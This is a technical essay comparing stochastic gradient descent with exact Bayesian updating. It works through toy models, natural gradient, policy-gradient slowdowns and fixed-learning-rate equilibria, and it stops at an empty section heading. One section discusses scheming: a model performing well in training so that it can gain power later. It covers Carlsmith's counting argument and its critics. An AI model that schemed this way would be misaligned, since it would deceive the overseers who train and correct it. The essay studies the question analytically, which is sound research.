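# Whether stochastic gradient descent accumulates evidence like exact Bayesian updating

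## The question and the concepts it needs

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), together with close variants such as Adam, is the standard method for training neural networks. It adjusts a single set of numbers step by step to improve the network's predictions. Bayesian updating is the rule in probability theory for revising the probabilities of all the hypotheses under consideration as data arrive. The two are similar enough that researchers have asked whether SGD is, in effect, a rough form of Bayesian updating. The answer matters most when two solutions predict the training data almost equally well and the slightly worse one is vastly more common among possible networks. Given enough data, exact Bayesian updating settles on the better solution, however small its advantage. SGD works from noisy estimates, and the advantage may be far smaller than the noise.

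### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters and written together as θ. Before training, a program draws them at random from the initialization distribution, which is usually Gaussian or uniform. A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives probability p to the token that actually follows, its loss on that example is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.693 nats, or one bit, when p is one half, and zero when p is 1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes most of the intelligence of current AI to one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and proposes that developers compare their models by average loss.

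To lower the loss, SGD takes a random batch of B examples and computes the gradient of their average loss, which is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. It then makes a small step the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (gradient of the average loss on the batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The gradient varies from batch to batch, and the random difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over all the data is called the gradient noise. Its typical size falls only as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so a batch a hundred times larger has a tenth of the noise.

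The loss gap, δ, is the difference between two solutions' average loss per example. The gaps that matter below are tiny. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If those figures are in nats per token, a gap of one millionth of a nat equals about 24 minutes of progress at the slower rate.

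### The Bayesian benchmark

A hypothesis's prior is its probability before updating on the training data, and its posterior is its probability after updating by Bayes' rule. Two hypotheses are easiest to compare using odds, the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose H1 has a high prior but predicts slightly worse than H2, which has a low prior. The prior ratio R is the prior of H1 divided by the prior of H2. For each independent example x, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the probability H1 assigns to x divided by the probability H2 assigns to x.

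Since loss is minus the logarithm of probability, each of those factors equals exp(−(loss of H1 on x − loss of H2 on x)). Multiplying the factors adds up the differences in the exponent. If H1 loses δ nats more per example on average, the total after n examples is about nδ, and so

odds of H1 over H2 after n examples = R · exp(−nδ).

The two hypotheses draw level when nδ = ln R, that is, at n = ln R / δ.

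Suppose R = 2^100, about 10^30, and δ = 10^-6. The natural logarithm of R is 69.3, so the prior favors H1 by 69.3 nats and the break-even point is at about 69 million examples. After that, every further 2.3 million examples cut the odds on H1 tenfold, and after 100 million examples in total its probability is about one in 20 trillion. Because the prior enters only through its logarithm, squaring R from 2^100 to 2^200 only doubles the data needed to break even, as halving δ does.

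The formula describes the typical case, because the difference on a single example can favor either hypothesis. If H2 is the true source of the data and H1 is very close to it, the summed difference has a standard deviation of roughly √(2nδ), about 12 nats at the break-even point, and the outcome is clear soon afterwards. In practice, both hypotheses are usually imperfect. If they typically disagree by 0.01 nats on an example, in either direction, the sum fluctuates by about 83 nats over 69 million examples, and even an exact Bayesian needs several times more data to be confident. No evidence is lost in the meantime, because every example's contribution stays in the sum.

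SGD carries forward only the current θ, not such a sum, and later steps can overwrite what an earlier example contributed. The effective sample size is the number of examples whose evidence the current parameters still reflect. If it levelled off below 69 million in the worked case, the prior would continue to outweigh the evidence however long training ran. The theory of training at a fixed learning rate describes how SGD's settings determine that limit, in terms of a noise floor and an effective temperature.

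### Scheming and the counting argument

These numbers matter in practice because of a dispute about scheming, which means performing well in training as a means to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, assuming the model is somewhat better than human-level, has coherent goals and understands its own situation. Much of the case for worry rests on what Carlsmith calls the counting argument.

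Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, a bounded stretch of training. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins in the episode, something that goes very closely with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because each gives it a reason to perform well now and gain power later (assuming, as the argument does, that scheming is a good strategy). More goals therefore lead to high-scoring schemers than to other high-scoring models, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

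Carlsmith has doubts about the strict form of this argument, in which SGD behaves like a uniform draw over individual models. Some classes of model may score better than others, and then the number of models in each class is a poor guide to which class SGD will select. Similarly, knowing that a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't help much in predicting where someone who loves Mexican food will eat. Carlsmith finds a version he calls "hazy" more persuasive. It holds that many routes seem to lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

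Two passages in the report raise the question of how SGD handles small advantages. In the first, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, a number he made up for illustration. He also supposes that each gradient step can cut the space of goals at least in half, which is one bit of selection. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the ratio, and training a model with more than a trillion parameters may well take over a million steps.

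The argument in that passage depends on the figure of one bit per step. A step can teach a network a lot about grammar or arithmetic, and so rule out nearly every setting of its parameters, without changing the ratio of schemers to non-schemers. The odds between the two classes change only if one predicts or scores better than the other. With δ = 10^-6 and batches of 1,000 examples, exact Bayesian updating gains 0.001 nats a step, about one seven-hundredth of a bit, so the hundred steps become 69,000. That is still a small part of a million-step run, but it assumes that SGD accumulates evidence as Bayes' rule does, and the second passage casts doubt on that assumption.

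Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training tolerates models that earn less reward than they could. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. Carlsmith estimates that ten steps of such reasoning would take about 0.1% of the computation in a network that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. He offers this as a hazy first calculation and adds that differences of this size could easily be "in the noise" compared with accidents such as how large a scratchpad the model has or how early its developers stop training. If so, one's expectations would depend on one's prior.

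The two passages have conflicting implications. Under the Bayesian formula, any steady difference eventually has a noticeable effect if training runs long enough. If SGD instead has a real threshold below which steady differences stop counting, training on differences that small leaves a prior ratio like 2^100 unchanged. Carlsmith guesses that slack is lower in pretraining than in later reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce it by training longer and on more data. The formula implies the same, since more data means a larger n.

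### Three meanings of volume

It is less clear what R measures. Writers refer to the "number" or "volume" of solutions and may mean any of three quantities, which can differ: a count of goals, the volume of parameter space around a finished network, or the size of the region from which training reaches that network.

The counting argument uses a count of goals, which is the hardest to define. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked the argument with a parallel case. Researchers had trained a network on 992 problems of four-digit addition. Some 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 correctly, and nearly all of them fail on the remaining problems, so a count of functions would imply that trained networks memorize and never generalize. That they do generalize is strong evidence against counting functions, but it does not rule out a count weighted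 by parameters, because far more parameter settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates the underlying difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one uniformly picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint. Goals likewise have no definite probabilities until someone specifies how training draws them, and Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that his "count" stands in loosely for such a measure.

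Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define local volume exactly in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network and move outwards in parameter space for as long as behaviour stays nearly the same, for instance within 0.01 nats of the original network's predictions. The local volume is the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution lands in that neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate it at one in 10^360,000,000, a negative log-probability of about 830 million nats. At that scale, two solutions whose log-volumes differ by one part in ten million differ in prior probability by a factor of more than 2^100, so a ratio of that size is not extreme for networks.

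Nobody can yet measure such a ratio of local volumes to within a hundred bits with any confidence. The method probes random directions and records how far each one runs before behaviour changes. Scherlis and Belrose show that the simplest version almost always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more heavily, but cannot say how close it is to the true volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that such estimates cover only the region reachable in straight lines from the centre, and that a chance alignment with flat directions can make a small region look larger than the others it is compared with.

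A basin of attraction is the set of initial parameters from which training ends in a given solution. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) argued that solutions which generalize well have overwhelmingly the largest basins, so a random start almost surely falls into one. Its experiments included six training runs for each combination of network and starting distribution, and every run reached a good solution. These few dozen successes are consistent with the claim, but they are too few to distinguish near-certainty from a 95% chance, let alone to show that basin sizes differ by a factor like 2^100. A basin can also be wide while the solution at its bottom is narrow.

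Even when mathematicians can calculate how many solutions of each kind exist, the count may not predict which kind training finds. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, analysed a simple network whose weights are all +1 or −1 and which has to classify random patterns. Most of its error-free solutions are isolated, meaning that a sizeable fraction of the weights must be flipped to reach the nearest other solution. Exponentially rarer solutions, which classify every pattern with room to spare, sit in dense regions full of further solutions. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior here is uniform over all solutions, so a sample from it would nearly always be an isolated one. Yet simple learning algorithms find the rare dense regions, so the accessibility of solutions matters more here than their number. Not all of those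 algorithms are forms of SGD, and binary weights are unlike those of ordinary networks.

### The rival answers

On one view, SGD is close to a Bayesian sampler. Scherlis and Belrose call the extreme form of this view the strong volume hypothesis, which says that the probability density of ending at parameters θ is proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior density and L is the total loss over the data. If two solutions have equal volume but one has a higher loss by δ per example, its probability is then exp(−nδ) times the other's, as in the benchmark. Scherlis and Belrose think the hypothesis is probably false of real networks. It holds in principle for a variant of SGD that adds carefully scaled random noise to every step, but only after unrealistically long training.

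Another view, which Scherlis and Belrose call the basin volume hypothesis, is that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior measure of the neighbourhood that contains it. Small differences in loss between such regions then have no effect, and R keeps the value it had before training. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) gives an early argument for the importance of volume, that the larger of two equally deep minima is much more likely in high dimensions. How far this extends to minima of slightly unequal depth depends on how the gap in loss compares with the gap in log-volume, and on the scale that training noise sets for that comparison.

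Training may also become locked early into whichever solution lies on its path, so that neither the final loss nor the final volume determines the outcome. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has to build organisms piece by piece and so rarely reaches some designs. He guesses that the path matters. In that case, a small, steady advantage could determine the outcome only if it acted before training was locked in, or if a path of decreasing loss to the favored solution remained open afterwards.

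An advantage smaller than the noise of a single step does not settle which of these views is right. A weak pull in a constant direction adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while independent random jolts add up only as its square root, so along an open slope the pull eventually outweighs the noise. Across a barrier there may be no such slope. The views also differ over what longer training at the same settings would do. If SGD accumulates evidence as Bayes' rule does, the log odds keep moving by δ nats with every new example. If it settles into a fixed balance between loss and volume, they stop moving. If the training path determines the outcome, the result varies with the random start and early training, and extra data at the end change little.

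## Solvable cases where gradient descent can be compared with Bayes' rule

### Estimating one mean

In a few simple problems, one can work out exactly what both SGD and Bayes' rule do with each example. The simplest is estimating an average. Suppose that numbers x arrive one at a time from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. A Bayesian who starts with no opinion about the mean has, after n examples, a posterior centred on their plain average m. The next example moves the centre to

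m_new = m_old + (x − m_old) / (n + 1)

The term in brackets is the error of the old estimate on the new example. The hundredth example moves the estimate by a hundredth of its error and the millionth by a millionth, so every example ends up with the same weight.

For SGD, the loss of an estimate θ on the example x is ½(x − θ)² plus a constant. A step on one example gives

θ_new = θ_old + η(x − θ_old)

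The two rules differ only in step size, which shrinks under Bayes' rule and stays at η under SGD with a constant learning rate. With a constant η, the newest example has weight η in the estimate, and the example k steps before it has weight η(1 − η)^k. At η = 0.01, an example's weight halves every 69 steps. This exponential forgetting is called fading memory.

The squares of these weights add up to η/(2 − η) in the long run, so the estimate is as precise as a plain average of (2 − η)/η examples, which is the effective sample size. At η = 0.01 this is 199, even after a billion steps. Batches of B examples make it B times larger.

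If two hypotheses place the mean a distance d apart and one of them is true, their losses differ by d²/2. A gap of 10^-6 nats corresponds to means about 0.0014 apart. At η = 0.01 and one example per step, SGD's estimate fluctuates around the true mean with a standard deviation of 0.07, fifty times that distance, so a single snapshot of θ is almost useless for choosing between the two hypotheses. Reducing the standard deviation to the distance between them would require an η of about 0.000004, which corresponds to an effective sample size of 500,000.

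The same forgetting removes the prior's influence. After 1,000 steps at η = 0.01, the starting point's weight is about 0.00004. So in a problem with a single valley, training at a constant learning rate doesn't preserve an initial preference against weak evidence, because the influence of both decays. A large prior ratio can persist only if something else maintains it, such as a difference in volume or a barrier between solutions.

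One of the two standard ways to recover the lost evidence is to lower the learning rate as 1/(n + 1), which turns SGD into the Bayesian rule for this problem. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) cites Robbins and Monro's 1951 result that noisy descent with a decreasing step size reaches an optimum.

The other is to keep η fixed and average all the successive values of θ. In that average, the example i places from the end has weight (1 − (1 − η)^i)/n, so at η = 0.01 all but the last few hundred examples have almost equal weight. The starting point has about as much weight as 99 examples, which soon becomes negligible as n grows.

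Averaging also works better than a learning rate of 1/n in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Let h be the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the parameter moves (in the problem above, h = 1). In a direction with h = 0.01, a learning rate of 1/n removes only 0.01/n of the remaining error at step n, so about 80% of the initial error remains after a billion examples. With the learning rate η fixed at 0.01, the starting point has only as much weight in the average of the iterates as about 10,000 of the billion examples.

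### Natural gradient and the Kalman filter

Rescaling each direction separately can also fix the 1/n schedule. The natural gradient, which Amari introduced in 1998, multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly a small change in the parameters alters the model's predictions, so the method takes longer steps in directions that affect the predictions less.

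Ollivier (2017) proved in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* that online natural gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1) at step t is identical to an extended Kalman filter. Kalman filters track a moving object, such as a spacecraft, from noisy measurements by maintaining a best estimate and a matrix describing its uncertainty. Here the filter estimates the parameter vector, which stays fixed, and uses the examples as measurements of it. The two algorithms agree at every step for any smooth model, provided that natural gradient descent updates its estimate of the Fisher matrix at the same 1/(t + 1) rate and does so before updating the parameters.

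For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the filter computes the exact Bayesian posterior. For a neural network, it only approximates the posterior, because it treats the network as linear around the current parameters. It also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters needs a trillion entries.

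Ollivier also worked out what other learning rates mean in Bayesian terms. A constant rate η corresponds to multiplying the log-likelihood of all earlier examples by 1 − η before adding each new one, which is the fading memory of the previous case. The filter does the same if its model has the true parameters drifting at random between examples, so natural gradient descent at a constant rate matches Bayesian updating for drifting parameters, up to the filter's approximation. With a rate that falls as 1/√t, the memory covers roughly the last √t examples, or about a thousand after a million steps. With a rate of 1/(t + t0), all examples keep their full weight and the prior counts as much as t0 examples.

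Faster forgetting can work better in practice. Ollivier notes that a 1/t rate is often too slow when training starts far from a good solution, because early examples contribute information about a region that the parameters have since left. If fading memory erases the prior too quickly, it can be restored with weight decay, which is a steady pull towards the prior's centre, and a matching correction to the Fisher matrix.

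In *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024) consider a learner that holds a whole probability distribution over the parameters. They prove that one natural-gradient step on the expected log-likelihood, with a learning rate of 1, reproduces Bayes' rule exactly whenever the prior is conjugate (its mathematical form survives updating). In these cases, exact updating has to store a running sum, to which it adds each new observation, and a counter, which it increases by 1. Jones and colleagues credit Khan and Rue with an earlier version of the result.

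SGD does not keep a count of the examples its parameters reflect. The parameters can hold something like the running sum, but without the count, the learning-rate schedule has to set the size of the next step. In a large network, the right count also differs between directions in parameter space, since some examples carry information about only a few parameters.

### Drawing posterior samples by gradient descent

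Gradient descent can reproduce the spread of the posterior, as well as the centre covered in the cases so far, if the randomness comes from the starting point. In one example, a model has two weights, a and b, with independent standard Gaussian priors, and the only data point is that a + b must equal 2. The exact posterior fixes the sum at 2 and leaves the difference a − b with its prior distribution. If gradient descent on the squared error starts from a and b drawn from the prior, it moves both weights by equal amounts, so their difference never changes, and training ends with their sum at 2. The final weights are therefore an exact draw from the posterior.

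The same argument covers any linear model with noiseless data and equal prior variances. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the data constrain and leaves their random initial values unchanged in all other directions. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" in a 2017 paper for the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces it to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010.

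Noisy data require two additions. Suppose the prior for a single number θ is a standard Gaussian and one measurement y has noise of variance 1. The posterior then has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Plain descent ends at y from every starting point, so all the spread disappears. To get it back, draw a start θ0 from the prior and an artificial error e from the noise distribution, and minimize

(y + e − θ)² + (θ − θ0)²

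The minimum lies at (y + e + θ0)/2, which has exactly the posterior mean and variance. *Subspace Splitting Fast Sampling from Gaussian Posterior Distributions of Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) proves the general Gaussian version, which perturbs the data and the prior mean.

Ordinary training adds no artificial errors and usually has no penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values. If it runs to convergence on a linear model, the data alone determine the fit in every direction they constrain, even weakly, whereas Bayes' rule would still weigh them against the prior. Gradient descent can therefore respond more strongly to a weak signal than exact Bayesian updating does, but this is limited by the time it takes to converge where the loss slopes gently.

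The comparison extends partly to very wide neural networks, because their outputs become nearly linear in their parameters during training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that training only the last layer of a randomly initialized network with squared error gives an exact posterior sample for noiseless data in the infinite-width limit. Training all the layers does not give a sample from any such posterior, because the random initial function and the changes made by training then have different statistical structures, and the initial function has too little variance to match. He and colleagues restore the match by adding a random, untrainable function to each network's output. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise treats exact Bayesian inference as a very special case of gradient-based training.

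These results support the idea that training follows the prior. Among solutions that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from a random start can reach each one with exactly its posterior probability under Bayes' rule. But all of those solutions have the same loss, so the results don't show how SGD treats two solutions whose losses differ by a small δ.

### A weak slope under strong noise

Consider a direction in parameter space along which the loss falls with a constant slope g. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single example's gradient in that direction. After t steps with batches of B examples, training has used n = tB examples. The slope has moved the parameter by ηgt, and the noise has moved it by a random amount of about ησ√(t/B). Dividing one by the other gives

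drift / diffusion = (g/σ) × √n

Suppose SGD moves along a constant slope g, and the noise in each gradient has standard deviation σ. The accumulated signal exceeds the noise once the number of gradients, n, exceeds (σ/g)². The learning rate cancels out of this comparison, and the batch size matters only through the total number of examples. A statistician who averaged the n gradients to find the sign of g would have a standard error of σ/√n, and so would need about as many. Either method would need several times more to give a reliable answer. On a constant slope, SGD therefore loses no evidence, even if g is a tiny fraction of the noise in each step.

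If the gap of 10^-6 nats is spread evenly over a path of length 1, then g = 10^-6. If the solutions at the two ends typically differ by 0.01 nats on an example, then σ = 0.01 and the threshold is 100 million examples. With batches of 1,000, the noise in a single step is 316 times the signal, but the accumulated signal equals the accumulated noise after 100,000 steps.

Detecting the slope takes far fewer steps than moving down it. At η = 0.01, those 100,000 steps carry the parameter about a thousandth of the way along the path. A million steps carry it about 1% of the way, give or take a third of a percentage point. Covering the whole path takes 100 million steps, or 100 billion examples, whereas an exact Bayesian facing a prior ratio of 2^100 reaches even odds after 69 million examples. The parameter stores the evidence, because its displacement is proportional to the sum of the loss differences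 on all the examples so far, but at these settings one nat of evidence moves it by only 0.00001.

A higher learning rate and natural gradient both reduce the number of steps needed without changing the threshold. Natural gradient divides by the Fisher information, which is about σ², or 0.0001, in this direction, so both the drift and the random motion become 10,000 times as fast.

When the loss is curved, however, gradient descent gradually forgets earlier gradients. With curvature h and learning rate η, each step pulls the parameter a fraction ηh of the way back to the optimum and shrinks the contribution of earlier gradients by the same fraction. Their influence therefore lasts about 1/(ηh) steps. Mandt and colleagues describe the resulting motion as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of random motion with a spring-like pull toward a fixed point. They assume Gaussian noise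 of constant size, small steps and a quadratic loss, and note that the early phase of training often violates these assumptions.

A weak additional pull g on a curved direction shifts the optimum by g/h. The shift stands out from the jitter in a single snapshot only if the effective sample size, now about 2B/(ηh), exceeds the same threshold as before, (σ/g)². With η = 0.01, B = 1,000 and h = 1, the effective sample size is about 200,000 examples, far short of the 100 million needed in the numerical case. With the same η and B, the shift would stand out only in flat directions, where h is below about 0.002.

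Forgetting does less harm than these figures might suggest, because a steady advantage appears in new examples as well as old ones. The average position over a long stretch of training remains shifted by g/h, however noisy each snapshot is. Lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the jitter and lengthens the memory, so the shift becomes visible as long as the low-rate stage covers about (σ/g)² examples. Evidence from an advantage that appeared only early in training would be gone by then.

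### A gate between two solutions

A network might also contain both solutions, so that training only has to shift reliance from one to the other. The following toy model shows how differently two gradient rules can handle that shift. Both solutions are complete and fixed. On each example, the network randomly uses the better one with probability p or the worse one with probability 1 − p, and training reduces the loss averaged over this choice. The only parameter is z, the log odds of using the better solution, so p is given by the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The odds start at R to 1 against the better solution, so z starts at −ln R.

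The average loss is a constant minus pδ, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Plain gradient descent therefore gives

plain gradient: z rises by η p(1 − p) δ per step.

The Fisher information for z is also p(1 − p), so dividing by it leaves

natural gradient: z rises by ηδ per step.

With η = 1 and one example per step, the natural-gradient rule is exactly Bayes' rule, since it adds each example's difference in loss to the log odds. The natural-gradient rule reaches even odds after ln R/(ηδ) steps. The plain rule also multiplies each step by p(1 − p), which is only about 1/R at first. Integrating 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z) from z = −ln R to 0 shows that the plain rule needs (R + 2 ln R − 1/R)/(ηδ) steps to reach even odds, which is close to R/(ηδ) for large R.

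The table shows the average number of steps to even odds for η = 1 and δ = 10^-6.

| Starting odds against the better solution | Natural gradient, as in Bayes' rule | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2.3 million | 14.5 million |
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.9 million | 1 billion |
| 1 million to 1 | 13.8 million | 1 trillion |
| 2^100 to 1 | 69 million | 1.3 × 10^36 |

Under the plain gradient, the ratio itself matters, not just its logarithm, and at 2^100 the better solution would never take over in practice. This is because a solution the network hardly ever uses has hardly any effect on the loss, so the gradient does little to increase its use. Noise is not the cause, since the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the noise in z as much as the signal. The plain rule remains slow after the crossing too. Once p is close to 1, the odds in favor of the better solution grow in proportion to the number of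 steps, while Bayesian odds grow exponentially.

The result assumes that the two solutions already exist inside the network and stay fixed, whereas training a real network would also keep changing them. R here is the initial weight of such a solution, not a count of goals or a volume of parameter space.

The update also depends on the loss. If a language model averages the two solutions' predicted probabilities instead of choosing between them, the plain-gradient change in z on each example is η(q − p), where q is the better solution's posterior probability after that one example. An example that favors the better solution strongly enough can move z by nearly the full η even when p is tiny, but the effect of a small difference is still proportional to p(1 − p). Averaging can also make it better to keep both solutions. If they disagree by about 0.01 nats on each example, the benefit of combining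 them exceeds a gap of 10^-6 nats in their average loss, and the loss is lowest with a weight of about 51% on the better one.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies this second kind of mixture using exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each solution's weight by the exponential of η times its gradient and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This update removes the factor p(1 − p), so a rare solution gains log odds as quickly as a common one would from the same gradient.

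### The same slowdown in reinforcement learning

Researchers have analysed systems closely related to the gate in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and receives rewards. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions to raise the expected reward. They usually assign each action a score, or logit, and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which generalizes the sigmoid to more than two options.

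*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for an action's score as the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With two actions whose rewards differ by δ, the gradient for the better one is p(1 − p)δ, where p is its probability, the same as in the gate. The paper proves that the method always converges to the best action, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks as 1/t. The constant in this bound becomes very large if the best action's probability is very small at any point in training.

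With three actions, a slightly worse action can come to dominate before the best one does. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the third action starts with a probability of 94%. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, training converges quickly. If the best starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the second-best action's score initially rises more than four times as fast, because the model tries that action more often. Once the second-best action dominates, the best action gains probability slowly, because its reward is only 0.1 higher and the model almost never takes it. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, report that training from this start needs over 7,000 iterations to escape the second-best action's dominance. Natural gradient at the earlier paper's learning rate of 0.4 would add 0.04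 to the log odds of the best action over the second-best at every step, making the best action the more probable of the two after about 40 steps.

Natural gradient also matches Bayesian accumulation in this setting. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient with softmax is the same as the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which adds each option's advantage to its log weight.

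The plain gradient can be far slower still on problems that require a sequence of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs cases in which the best action's score falls for a long initial stage, because the action's benefit appears only after the model has learned to act well in later states. According to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the number of iterations needed to come within a fixed distance of the best result can grow faster than exponentially with the planning horizon. These are worst cases, but they use exact gradients, so noise does not cause the delay.

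Early commitment also makes the plain gradient slow to respond when evidence changes direction. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by making the same choice as the other. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The total regret (loss relative to the best fixed choice) of Hedge, a multiplicative-weights method, stays nearly constant however long the game is, while that of softmax policy gradient grows with the game's length. By the time the opponent switches, policy gradient rarely plays tails, so it learns slowly that tails now wins. Adding a third action that always loses makes its regret grow in proportion to the game's length.

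Mei and Osband propose giving less weight to updates from actions with below-average reward, especially rare ones. In an idealized version of the method, their bound on the time to leave a bad starting region depends on the initial probability ratio only through its logarithm, as in Bayes' rule. However, the bound also contains a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the total initial probability of all actions other than the dominant one. With only two actions, ε is the probability of the better action, so the bound again depends on R itself and not only on its logarithm. The method removes the interference from bad third options, which is the main problem in their example, but it does not remove the basic difficulty of the two-solution gate.

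That difficulty comes from the choice of parameters, and another choice can remove it. *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that exponentiated gradient, in the limit of small steps, is plain gradient descent on a different set of variables. Suppose the gate's trainable parameter is a number u with p = u²/4. Plain descent on u then multiplies p by about 1 + ηδ at each step, and the better solution reaches even odds after roughly ln R/(ηδ) steps. Something similar can happen in a layered network, where the strength of a path through two layers is the product of two weights. If the weights are about equal, each speeds up the other's growth and the path strengthens exponentially. A rare solution could therefore take over in one network and stall in another that started with the same mixture.

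## Theory of training at a fixed learning rate

At a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving the parameters even after thousands of passes through the data, because each batch displaces them and the slope of the loss pulls them back. The share of time they spend in each region can still settle. These long-run shares make up the stationary distribution, and they determine how strongly SGD ultimately favors parameters with slightly lower loss. For the simplest kind of gradient noise, we can derive this distribution in a few lines of algebra.

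### From noisy steps to a stationary distribution

Write L(θ) for the average loss over all the data. Suppose that a single example's gradient differs from the gradient of L by random noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, independently of the other coordinates, and that σ² is the same everywhere in parameter space. Noise of this kind is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by B, so one step of SGD is

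θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old) + η × (noise with variance σ²/B)

The last term shifts each coordinate by a random amount with variance η²σ²/B. It helps to measure training time in units of 1/η steps, because the slope then moves the parameters about equally far in one unit whatever the learning rate. Variances of independent shifts add up, so in one unit of time the noise contributes a variance of (1/η) × η²σ²/B = ησ²/B. When the steps are small, the motion is close to a continuous one:

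dθ = −∇L(θ) ds + √(2T) dW, where 2T = ησ²/B

Here s is time and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. Physicists call this the Langevin equation and use it to describe a particle in a liquid when a force pulls the particle one way and molecules jostle it at random.

In the stationary distribution, two flows of probability cancel. Take one dimension, write p for the probability density, and let a prime mark the rate of change with θ. The slope produces a flow of −pL′. The jitter spreads probability from crowded places to emptier ones, which produces a flow of −Tp′. If the two add up to zero everywhere, then p′/p = −L′/T, and therefore

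p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T), with T = ησ²/(2B)

The same formula holds in any number of dimensions, where T is the effective temperature. Loss differences much smaller than T hardly affect where SGD spends its time, while differences many times larger than T determine it almost completely. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, limits this result to special cases such as roughly isotropic noise.

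The continuous equation also introduces an error. In a valley with curvature h, it gives the parameter a variance of T/h. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives the exact variance for finite steps, which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). The true variance is 5% larger at ηh = 0.1 and twice as large at ηh = 1, and SGD becomes unstable at ηh = 2. Networks often reach curvatures at which training is only marginally stable, as Xu, Beneventano and colleagues recount in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), so T/h can be far from the true variance in the steepest directions even when the noise is isotropic.

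### How evidence saturates

Suppose that the loss has many separate wells (low-loss regions), all of the same shape. For every well of type H2 there are R wells of type H1, and the H1 wells are shallower by δ. The probability of finding SGD in a well is the integral of exp(−L/T) over that well. Since the shapes match, the integrals for one H1 well and one H2 well differ only by the factor exp(−δ/T), and so

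odds of H1 over H2 in equilibrium = R · exp(−δ/T)

This is the Bayesian formula with 1/T in place of n, the number of examples. 1/T depends only on the learning rate, the batch size and the gradient noise, so once SGD reaches equilibrium, training on more examples at the same settings doesn't change the odds. The odds favor H2 only if δ is larger than T ln R. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves T and so doubles the weight of the evidence.

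R is a ratio of volumes in this formula, so it keeps its force after SGD has forgotten its starting point.

### A worked example with a million parameters

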